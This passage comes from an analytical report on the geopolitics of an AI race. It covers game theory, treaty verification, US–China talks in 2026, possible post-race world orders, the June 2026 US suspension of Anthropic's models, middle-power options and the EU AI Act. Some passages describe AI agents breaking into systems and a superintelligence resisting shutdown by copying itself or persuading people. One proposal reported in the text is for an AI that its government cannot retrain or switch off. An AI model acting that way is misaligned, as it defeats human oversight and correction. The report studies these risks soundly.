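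These scores leave out the chance that a racing country loses control of its AI. Suppose that would be as bad as domination by the rival, and so scores 0. If racing brings a 50% risk of it, both scores for racing fall by half:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 (2 with the risk) | 2 (1 with the risk) |

When the risk is included, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better to hold back too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. It should race only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to race, so this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and the outcome depends on whether each country trusts the other to hold back.

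The change comes at a risk of 25%, where racing alone is worth 4 × 0.75, or 3. Two governments in the same position could therefore disagree about signing an agreement simply because they disagree about how hard superintelligence is to control. A government that thought losing control was much worse than foreign domination would hold back at a lower risk.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the scores differently. They lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage is doubtful, and the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because of its dangers. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is only just true, because with their new scores racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. Their argument needs further support, such as the extra benefits they expect from cooperation.

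Inspections can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both countries promise to hold back, and inspectors have a probability d of catching a cheater early enough for its rival to start racing too. With the original scores, cheating is worth 4 − 2d on average, which is less than the 3 for mutual restraint if d is above 50%. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, d would have to be above 87.5%. People who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage therefore need almost perfect inspections, a higher standard than people who doubt it need.

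### What inspectors could check

Satellites can count missile silos because silos take months to dig and don't move. When the superpowers first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, they relied mainly on these counts and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, also allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year before it expired in February 2026.

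An AI model is a file that its owner can easily copy and hide, and the same file can be used to write advertisements or plan air strikes. Inspectors would therefore learn little from counting models, even if they could find them all.

Chips are much easier to count because only a few factories can make the best ones. Inspectors could compare the number of chips those factories sold with the number found in data centres. They could also look for unexplained electricity use. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a site with 100,000 chips uses 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 American homes.

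Inspectors wouldn't need to find every chip. Suppose a dangerous training run takes 90 days on 100,000 chips. A country that hid 10,000 chips would need about 900 days, which would give spies and defectors plenty of time to expose the project. But if better methods halved the necessary computing every year, an equivalent run started two years later would take only 225 days. An agreement would therefore have to lower its limits on computing regularly.

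A limit on training runs also wouldn't cover AI research done by existing models, which can look like ordinary customer use from the outside. To tell the difference, inspectors would need records of what the chips were doing, and companies would worry about revealing their secrets. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence from METR's investigation to protect such secrets, even though METR was not working for a rival government.

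Promises about military AI are the hardest to check, because a software update can change when a drone opens fire. But governments can limit behaviour that the other side can see. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would not simulate attacks on each other. Neither navy needed inspectors, because its own crews would notice a violation. A similar agreement today could require drones to stay a certain distance from crewed ships.

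Some promises need little checking because governments would gain little by breaking them. If a government wants, for its own safety, to keep people in control of its nuclear weapons, it has no strong reason to cheat on a pledge to do so. That could change if it decided it needed a "dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders.

### The Baruch Plan and later treaties

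In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to reactors. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its weapons once the system was working. No country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the ban on weapons to come first and inspections later, and it refused to give up its veto. The plan failed within a few years.

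*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to one of them, the Baruch Plan, America's 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed because of growing hostility between the superpowers, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Another concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. China could easily see an American proposal to freeze AI at today's levels in the same way.

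The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did much better. According to work that Hatz cites, it became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing may already share a similar interest in keeping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, but they do not yet agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like.

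AI is in some ways harder to limit by treaty than nuclear weapons, because it has countless civilian uses, companies do most of the work, and experts disagree about the danger. But under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors already visit commercial factories whose products could be used to make weapons, following rules that protect business secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale.

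Even failed plans can matter. Some of the historians in Hatz's review argue that the shock of the atomic bomb briefly let governments discuss ideas that would normally have seemed absurd. The AI incidents of summer 2026 may have had a similar but smaller effect. Two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the United States and China agreed to talk about AI incidents.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

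The two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed the technology's risks, and China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry, according to Chinese state radio, as cited in 24 часа's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*.

In September 2026, negotiators at trade talks discussed AI again. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for AI incidents. Beijing described both in similar terms, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. Before the announcement, Trump had written that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same.

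The incident channel could be useful even if the two countries never agree to slow down. A quick message from Washington might stop Beijing from mistaking a break-in by American AI agents for sabotage. But the American government would first have to know about the break-in. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says both countries would need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and then a shared threshold for when the governments tell each other. He thinks unauthorised access by an AI agent would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

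Chinese negotiators left the details for November because time was short, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary suggests that the two sides define a "major risk", set a deadline for reporting incidents, and agree on consequences for missing it. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

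The two sides set the meeting for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but much vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation were enough, software could then choose thousands of targets.

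VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put the agreement in a written statement. Beijing's account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but did not mention military limits. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

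The wider competition continued. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips in other countries, and China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two leaders spoke warmly but made no major breakthrough. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

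### Summits and UN talks

Countries have tried to set standards for military use of AI at a separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

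Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but they have not done so. A group of government experts had until a review conference in November 2026 to draft the elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so one country can block a text that nearly all the others support. Even if the group agreed on a draft, governments would still have to negotiate the treaty itself.

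Supporters of a treaty could avoid this problem by negotiating elsewhere, as governments did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997. In November 2025, 156 countries voted in a UN committee for a resolution supporting further work on autonomous weapons, while the United States and Russia voted against it. A treaty without the major military powers would do little to restrain a race between them, although the landmine ban influenced some countries that never joined, including the United States for a time.

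### Calls to slow down together

In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, coordinate the speed of progress within the industry, and seek global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the essay's main point and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, the news agency ANI reported in September. Mark Zuckerberg suggested the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

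Outside evaluators could help companies trust each other, because a company that knows its competitor is testing carefully has less reason to hurry. Agreeing on how fast to develop AI is harder, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Companies would probably need the government's permission. An American agreement would also leave out Chinese companies.

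On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported that month. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. It covers how companies manage their AI but doesn't limit how fast they improve it, so a company could follow every provision and keep racing.

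Leading Chinese experts oppose slowing AI development. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development matters more than anything else, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, where safety standards and compulsory accident reports have not stopped progress. The forum's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, said that AI had already begun to improve itself. These experts might accept much of the testing and reporting Amodei wants, even though they reject his main demand, a slowdown.

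### Would an agreement help the cheater?

Many sceptics expect the United States to keep its promises and China to break them. Journalists, courts and disgruntled employees can expose American companies that cheat, whereas the Chinese government can order a company to keep quiet.

But China would have reasons to worry about American cheating too. The United States has far more chips, so it could advance AI further and faster if the agreement collapsed. It could also hide a project among many more legitimate data centres. This lead in chips also gives the United States some protection against Chinese cheating, provided it does not give up its chip export controls to get China to sign.

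The type of limit also matters. Suppose American AI is seven months ahead. If both countries agree to stop at a certain level of capability, American companies will reach it first and have to wait, and their lead will be gone seven months later. If both agree to halve their speed, the gap in capability stays the same and the rival needs 14 months to close it. A ceiling favours the country that is behind and a speed limit favours the leader, so each government could sincerely want an agreement and still reject the other's version.

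Compulsory safety tests before each large advance might be easier to accept. If each test took three months, each country would be delayed by three months at every stage it reached. The leader would keep its seven-month lead, and both countries would have more time for safety work. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The tests would also have to cover models that companies use only internally, since those could do the research that starts an intelligence explosion.

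Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a more general case for trying to agree on limits. They think no government can be certain that its rival will race whatever happens, because holding back makes a rival less likely to race. They leave open whether a country that did have that certainty should hold back. Their argument favours a serious offer of limits even if the offer may fail, as long as the country making it can resume its work quickly. A leading country can also show restraint alone, but a shared limit gives it something in return.

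A bad agreement could be worse than none if it made governments feel safe while secret work continued. That risk is much greater for a ban on superintelligence that nobody can check than for a channel for communicating about incidents, which requires little of governments and gives them almost nothing to gain by cheating. The United States and China have so far chosen the safer kind of agreement, which does not stop either from racing to develop AI.

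## What order would follow a war or a won race?

If talks do not stop the race, it could end with a winner, a war or a long stalemate. Each outcome would leave an international order, meaning the rules states follow and the balance of power that sustains them. The order after the Second World War, for example, included the United Nations, a dominant dollar, and American and Soviet troops in central Europe. Anyone predicting the order after an AI race has to explain how it would arise and what would stop dissatisfied states from overturning it.

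### Six possible orders

In the most extreme case, one state gains a decisive strategic advantage and rules the rest. Political scientists call the present system anarchic because no authority stands above states, and Rendall and colleagues say a decisive lead could make it a hierarchy. Without occupying other countries, the dominant state could let them run their own schools and courts as long as none of them built a rival AI, and enforce that rule by watching chips and power stations. Past empires often weakened when a ruler died, generals rebelled or soldiers refused to fire. AI soldiers and officials would not age and might never disobey, so this order could outlast any earlier empire if its rulers kept control of the AI and did not fight each other.

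If the United States and China stay close in AI capability, each might lead a bloc whose members buy its chips, run its models and follow its technical standards. Nuclear deterrence would keep either leader from conquering the other. Smaller members would stay in their bloc because switching would be hard. A government that had built its tax and health systems around American models, for example, might need years to rebuild them around Chinese ones.

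A handful of states might share the lead in AI instead. Katzke and Futerman describe proposals for a coalition of democracies, led by the United States, to develop superintelligence first. If the partners received copies of the model, several states would be AI-capable, and theft by foreign spies could have the same effect. These states would all benefit from preventing others from catching up, for instance by controlling chip sales. Their arrangement would last until one of them thought it could do better alone or sold the technology to an outsider.

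AI could also spread so widely that no state gains much from leading. This is more likely if progress slows, because states that are behind would have time to catch up. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, includes a new "AI winter", a period of disappointment and falling investment, among its five scenarios. AI would stay widespread because models cost little to copy and nobody can take back a model that millions of people have downloaded. But if terrorists used a model to make a biological weapon, the major powers would probably try to restrict the technology again.

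Governments might instead negotiate limits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theory study, finds that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests if the harm to it from an uncontrolled superintelligence would exceed its expected gain from supremacy. Inspections would help sustain such an agreement, but a government might still leave it if researchers announced a promising way to control superintelligence.

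People might also lose control of AI, which Rendall and colleagues say "might itself become the hierarch". A superintelligence would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and might do so by copying itself across the internet or persuading people to leave it running. People could also lose control gradually by being displaced from decision-making, which the workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* lists as a risk of adopting AI too heavily. Presidents and parliaments might still exist but approve whatever their AI recommended, because a government that checked every decision would fall behind its rivals. RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* describes a milder possibility, in which states have to work with intelligent machines as another set of actors.

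### How few states hold the compute and the models

The distribution of AI today is closest to the two-bloc order. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025, measured by performance, China had about 15%, and all other countries together had the remaining 10%. Leading models were also concentrated in 2024, when the United States had 40 notable models, China had 15 and Europe had three.

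These figures are old for such a fast-moving field. They also count chips by location, and the country where a chip is located may not control it. If an American company owns a data centre in the Persian Gulf, the US government can restrict what the company does there. The share of compute that other countries could use against American or Chinese wishes was therefore probably below 10%.

In the United States, companies own most of the compute and the models. Segal notes that the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. If the United States won the race, a company might therefore own the winning AI. The government could try to take command of it, but AI companies and the government do not always agree. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over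 the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, even though American forces were using its model Claude in operations in Iran. In China, by contrast, Segal sees little doubt that the Communist Party commands the technology companies.

### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) examines where an unrestrained race would lead. It assumes that governments fail to agree on limits, and focuses on cases in which AI improves quickly and automates the main bottlenecks in AI research. From then on in these cases, every strategically important capability depends on how good a state's strongest AI is at AI research. The best AI also improves fastest, so the leader extends its lead and can turn it into overwhelming military power. Superpowers therefore race to build superintelligence first.

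The study derives three outcomes:

- One superpower achieves a global dominance that nobody can challenge.
- A superpower that is about to lose attacks the leader, and a major war follows.
- People lose control of the AI, which causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.

A middle power in this world can neither compete nor force the superpowers to stop. It may resort to the "Vassal's Wager", the study's term for allying with one superpower and hoping it wins. The wager can succeed only if that superpower reaches superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a war with its rivals. Even then, the ally keeps its sovereignty only if the superpower chooses to respect it, because the ally would have no way to resist.

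Whether the wager is a bad one depends on the alternative. Suppose the patron has a 60% chance of winning the race, and whoever wins has a 70% chance of keeping control and an 80% chance of avoiding war. Suppose also that the winner would respect the independence of its own allies with a probability of 80%, of neutral countries with 50%, and of its rival's allies with 20%. The ally's chance of staying independent is then

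0.7 × 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 31%.

A neutral country's chance is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 28%.

On these invented numbers, choosing a side adds only three percentage points, because a war or a rogue AI would ruin neutral countries too. The middle power would gain more by helping to prevent the war. If the chance of avoiding it rose from 80% to 95%, even a neutral country would have about a 33% chance of staying independent. Choosing a side looks better if the winner would treat its allies much better than everyone else.

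### Do the three outcomes follow?

Most of the study's reasoning holds given its assumptions, but it omits at least two possible outcomes. Both superpowers could reach superintelligence at nearly the same time, in which case neither might dominate. A frightening accident could also make them stop racing. The study excludes this second outcome by assuming that governments do not agree on effective limits, which becomes less plausible as the danger becomes more obvious.

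A state losing the AI race might not attack its rival. Burdette and Demelash think a preventive war over AGI is unlikely. Rendall and colleagues suggest that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. They add that a state would be more likely to risk war if its rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Dominance may not be permanent. If an empire has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting a century is 0.98^100, or about 13%. For dominance to last, AI would have to remove nearly all the usual causes of collapse, including quarrels among the few people in charge.

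The answer depends most on whether a single factor decides who is powerful. The mechanisms that CNAS lists, such as faster growth and influence over information, could favour different countries. American companies might use better models to speed up research, while China, with its lead in industrial robots, might gain more in manufacturing. Cheap open models might also give China more influence in poorer countries. In that case, no single milestone in AI would settle the international order.

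The CNAS approach suits an AI that people have to apply to one job after another. The modelling study is more convincing if AI can do every job, including improving itself and organising the factories. The study also considers what would happen if progress levelled off before that point, but without detailed forecasts. It warns that weaker AI could still undermine nuclear deterrence, concentrate power through mass unemployment or manipulate voters on a huge scale. A middle power would also lose diplomatic leverage if American and Chinese companies automated much of its economy. A very unequal order could therefore arise without superintelligence or a war.

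### What happened after 1945

From 1945 to 1949, the United States had a nuclear monopoly and produced roughly half of the world's manufactured goods. It still did not keep the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe or stop the Communists from winning the Chinese civil war in 1949 against a government it had supported.

The victors of 1945 gained more from the institutions they created. The United Nations Charter gave the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China permanent seats on the Security Council, each with a veto. Governments signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test, so the seats came from membership of the winning alliance rather than from nuclear weapons. The seats have lasted because all five countries must agree to any amendment of the Charter. Britain and France kept theirs even after they lost their empires.

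The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised a state as a nuclear power only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which limited the group to the same five. Most other countries accepted this unequal bargain because they did not want nuclear-armed neighbours. The treaty also promised them access to civilian nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. France and China joined only in 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb.

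The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, while the permanent seats on the UN Security Council have lasted more than 80. A state with a temporary lead in AI might therefore keep more influence by making a bargain than by trying to stay ahead. For example, a treaty could let states that already had frontier AI keep it, and offer the others new medicines and cheap AI services if they promised not to build frontier AI themselves. Countries that missed the cut-off date would probably resent the treaty, as India resented the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

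People who expect AI to give a decisive advantage can reasonably object to this comparison because atomic bombs, unlike AI, could not help design their successors. In the late 1940s the United States could hardly have stopped the Soviet nuclear programme without a war, but a superintelligence might find a way to disable a rival's project. The comparison shows that a monopoly on a terrible weapon was not enough to rule the world, but it is much weaker evidence about a technology that could stop others from copying it.

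### What would a war leave behind?

The United States came out of the Second World War with its factories undamaged and much larger than before. A major war with China might leave neither country in that position. AI dominance depends on chips, the factories that make them, and electricity, all of which would be obvious targets.

Suppose a war began with compute divided among countries as it was in 2025, and destroyed 90% of America's and half of China's. Each would then have 7.5% of the world's pre-war total. If the other countries' 10% survived, they would together have more than either the United States or China. They would not automatically act together, but the United States and China might need their help to rebuild.

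After a war, new chips could be hard to get for years. Taiwan's factories might be in the war zone, and ASML's most advanced machines each contain more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Suppose a country had 500,000 working chips left and 10% of them failed each year. Without replacements, it would have about 295,000 after five years. Its best models would probably survive as backups, but it could run fewer copies of them each year.

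A larger war would make it less likely that a few states would dominate the world through AI afterwards. A short war at sea between two countries might leave nearly all their data centres standing, so the country that had more chips before the war would still have more after it. That country might also win control over the supply of new chips. After a nuclear war, the survivors would need food, clean water and power for their hospitals long before they needed AI.

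### The withdrawal of June 2026

In June 2026 other countries learned how quickly they could lose access to American AI in peacetime. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while a few partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and which they used to defend computer systems.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that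 a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If those tests were sound, the ban denied foreign hackers little that they could not get elsewhere, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result.

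According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. At that point Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to expand access to Mythos 5 to other partners, including foreign ones.

The US attached conditions when it lifted the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) cites a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that his department could bring the restrictions back.

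OpenAI's newest model was also slow to reach foreign users. OpenAI said it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the group consisted of about 20 companies approved by the government. OpenAI then scheduled the general release for 9 July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the company needed permission and said such decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed to an executive order of 2 June that rules out compulsory federal licences for releasing AI models. The Commerce Department still used export controls ten days after that order.

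National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. It also warns that many companies use such models indirectly. For example, a foreign bank that never bought Fable 5 could still lose a customer-service system that relied on it.

The order followed a dispute about one model's safeguards. It made no exception for allies, though there is no sign that it was aimed at them. An allied government could therefore lose access to American AI without having quarrelled with Washington. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch".

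The harm was limited because customers could go back to slightly older models and the shutdown lasted less than three weeks. The United States also had something to lose. Segal warns that other countries may trust American technology less and adopt it more slowly if Washington politicises its relationship with AI companies.

Britain went through something similar after the Second World War. British scientists had helped to build the atomic bomb, and in 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt agreed with Winston Churchill that the two countries would continue to cooperate after the war. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended nearly all of this cooperation. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952, and the two countries resumed close nuclear cooperation in 1958. Britain could build the bomb because its scientists already knew much of the work, but few countries that rent an American AI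 model have scientists with comparable knowledge of how to build one.

### Assured access

A middle power could try to ensure that Washington would lose too much by cutting off its access to AI. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, recommends that middle powers demand the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for allied armed forces. In return, they could host data centres, invest in AI companies and support American foreign policy. They would also need a believable alternative, which in practice means China.

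The United Arab Emirates has made a deal of this kind. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, says the country gave up its hopes of full technological independence in return for access to advanced American models and a place in Stargate, an American project to build giant data centres. It could bargain because it had money and energy to offer, so a poorer country would get worse terms.

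Hosting a data centre would not have kept Fable 5 available in June, because the order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. A contract could require notice before any cut-off, or let the customer keep running the version it already had. The US government might still override the contract on national security grounds, but doing so would break a public promise.

A middle power that keeps its access to frontier AI might stay rich without building its own. Forethought argues that AI produces value only when people combine it with factories, expertise, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies sell similar models, competition should also keep prices low. This outlook is more hopeful than the modelling study's scenario, in which foreign companies automate whole economies. Forethought's argument is strong while AI still needs local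 workers and factories, but weaker once robots can replace them.

### Control of scarce inputs

Some middle powers make things the superpowers need. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips use. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* acknowledges that these countries could delay a superpower's AI programme by refusing to sell, but predicts that the superpowers would develop their own supply chains in a handful of years.

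Until then, the leverage could be considerable. If a superpower would otherwise double its compute every year, a one-year embargo would leave it with half the compute it had planned, and a three-year embargo with an eighth. The superpower could keep using its existing chips, so an embargo would do much less to stop an intelligence explosion that lasted only a few months.

An embargo would also be dangerous for the country that imposed it. ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives Washington a say in where the company sells them, and Taiwan depends on American support against China. Forethought says middle powers should ultimately be prepared to threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States, but admits that this is far beyond what politicians would now consider. A country that relies on American troops for its defence would struggle to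 make such a threat credible.

Forethought also passes on a suggestion that middle powers demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the centres if the US had superintelligence and stopped sharing. The US would have to give foreign governments power over its most valuable industry, which seems very unlikely unless it desperately needed their chips.

Britain and France could in theory use their nuclear weapons to deter a dangerous AI project. According to the modelling study, this would work badly because the red line would be unclear and they would have no smaller step to take before a nuclear strike. Few people would believe that France would start a nuclear war because an American company had begun a training run.

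### Pooling

Several middle powers could build frontier AI together. Anton Leicht, who studies AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for a podcast in June 2026, reported the estimate. The cost would average $125 billion a year, less than half of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. The G7 members other than the United States could afford it.

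Leicht thinks a joint project to build a model probably won't happen. Finance ministries would have to borrow for a speculative project with no business case, while facing pressure from Washington and opposition at home. The partners would also have to agree on who could use the model in a war and whether one member could veto its use.

Europe has paid to duplicate an American service before. It built the Galileo satellite navigation system partly because the US military controls GPS, even though GPS is free. Galileo began its first services in 2016, more than a decade after European governments approved it. A late navigation system is still useful, but an AI model that took that long to build would be obsolete before anyone could use it.

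Countries would find it easier to buy AI together than to build it together. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* suggests that in some layers of the AI industry, the combined size of a coalition's market may matter more than national self-sufficiency. A group of countries that negotiated as one customer could ask for guarantees that none of them would get alone.

Another AI power would not necessarily make the world safer. Forethought's essay points out that with more independent powers, the failure of one country's political system is less likely to become a failure for the whole world. But it also accepts that more powers could mean more wars, more racing and more difficulty controlling biological weapons.

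### Fallback systems

A government can also prepare to manage without the newest foreign models. It could run an open model on chips it owns, design its software so that it can change suppliers, and practise switching before it has to. This costs far less than building frontier AI. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so their developers might stop publishing new ones, but copies a government had already downloaded would still work.

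If a country's fallback model is six months behind the frontier, a tax office might hardly notice, but a power company defending itself against hackers who have the newest model could be in serious trouble. Fallback systems are therefore useful when public services are suddenly interrupted, but they don't help much when a country has to compete with an opponent that still has the best AI.

Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Success would make them richer, but it would also make losing access to frontier AI more painful. A country that adopts AI quickly therefore needs a tested fallback more than one that has barely started.

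None of these preparations would protect a middle power from a state with a decisive strategic advantage. To guard against that, Forethought proposes that middle powers insist, while they still have leverage, on a superintelligence that would refuse to help the United States or China crush them. The refusal would be binding only if the American government could not retrain, replace or switch off the AI, even by force. Forethought acknowledges that this would mean permanently handing political and military power to an AI, and that checking the arrangement would be like predicting who would win a civil war.

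## What do Europe's AI rules cover, and what do they leave out?

Besides money and scarce machines, Europe has influence because foreign AI companies must obey EU law if they want European customers. The AI Act of 2024 applies to anyone who offers an AI system or a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever they are based. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. It therefore covers American and Chinese frontier models sold in Europe, but it does not cover weapons.

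*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU with 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. Of the 20, only the EU legally requires companies that build general-purpose AI models to evaluate them.

### Duties on model developers

Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on a model what it can and cannot do, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

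Systemic risk is the category of risk that matters most for great-power competition. It covers large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as help with making chemical weapons. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission, the EU's executive, can add models trained with less computing, and a developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk.

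The threshold of 10^25 operations is now low. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 100,000 chips would reach it in less than three days and pass it about 30 times over in 90 days. The rule therefore covers frontier models and many weaker ones. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce an equally capable model with less.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers, which could make it harder for a rival state to steal the model's weights.

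The Act does not control what foreign armies do with these models. If the Pentagon uses a model that is also sold in Europe, the developer has these duties because of the European sales. The Act would impose no duties on a government project that never offered its model in Europe.

### Powers, fines and staff

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, access models to evaluate them, and order a developer to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). In serious cases it can restrict a model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

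The maximum fine for a model developer is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion. That would be significant, but it might not stop a developer that expected superintelligence to be worth far more. Losing the European market could be a stronger deterrent.

The AI Office may struggle to check what developers tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

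### What the Omnibus delayed

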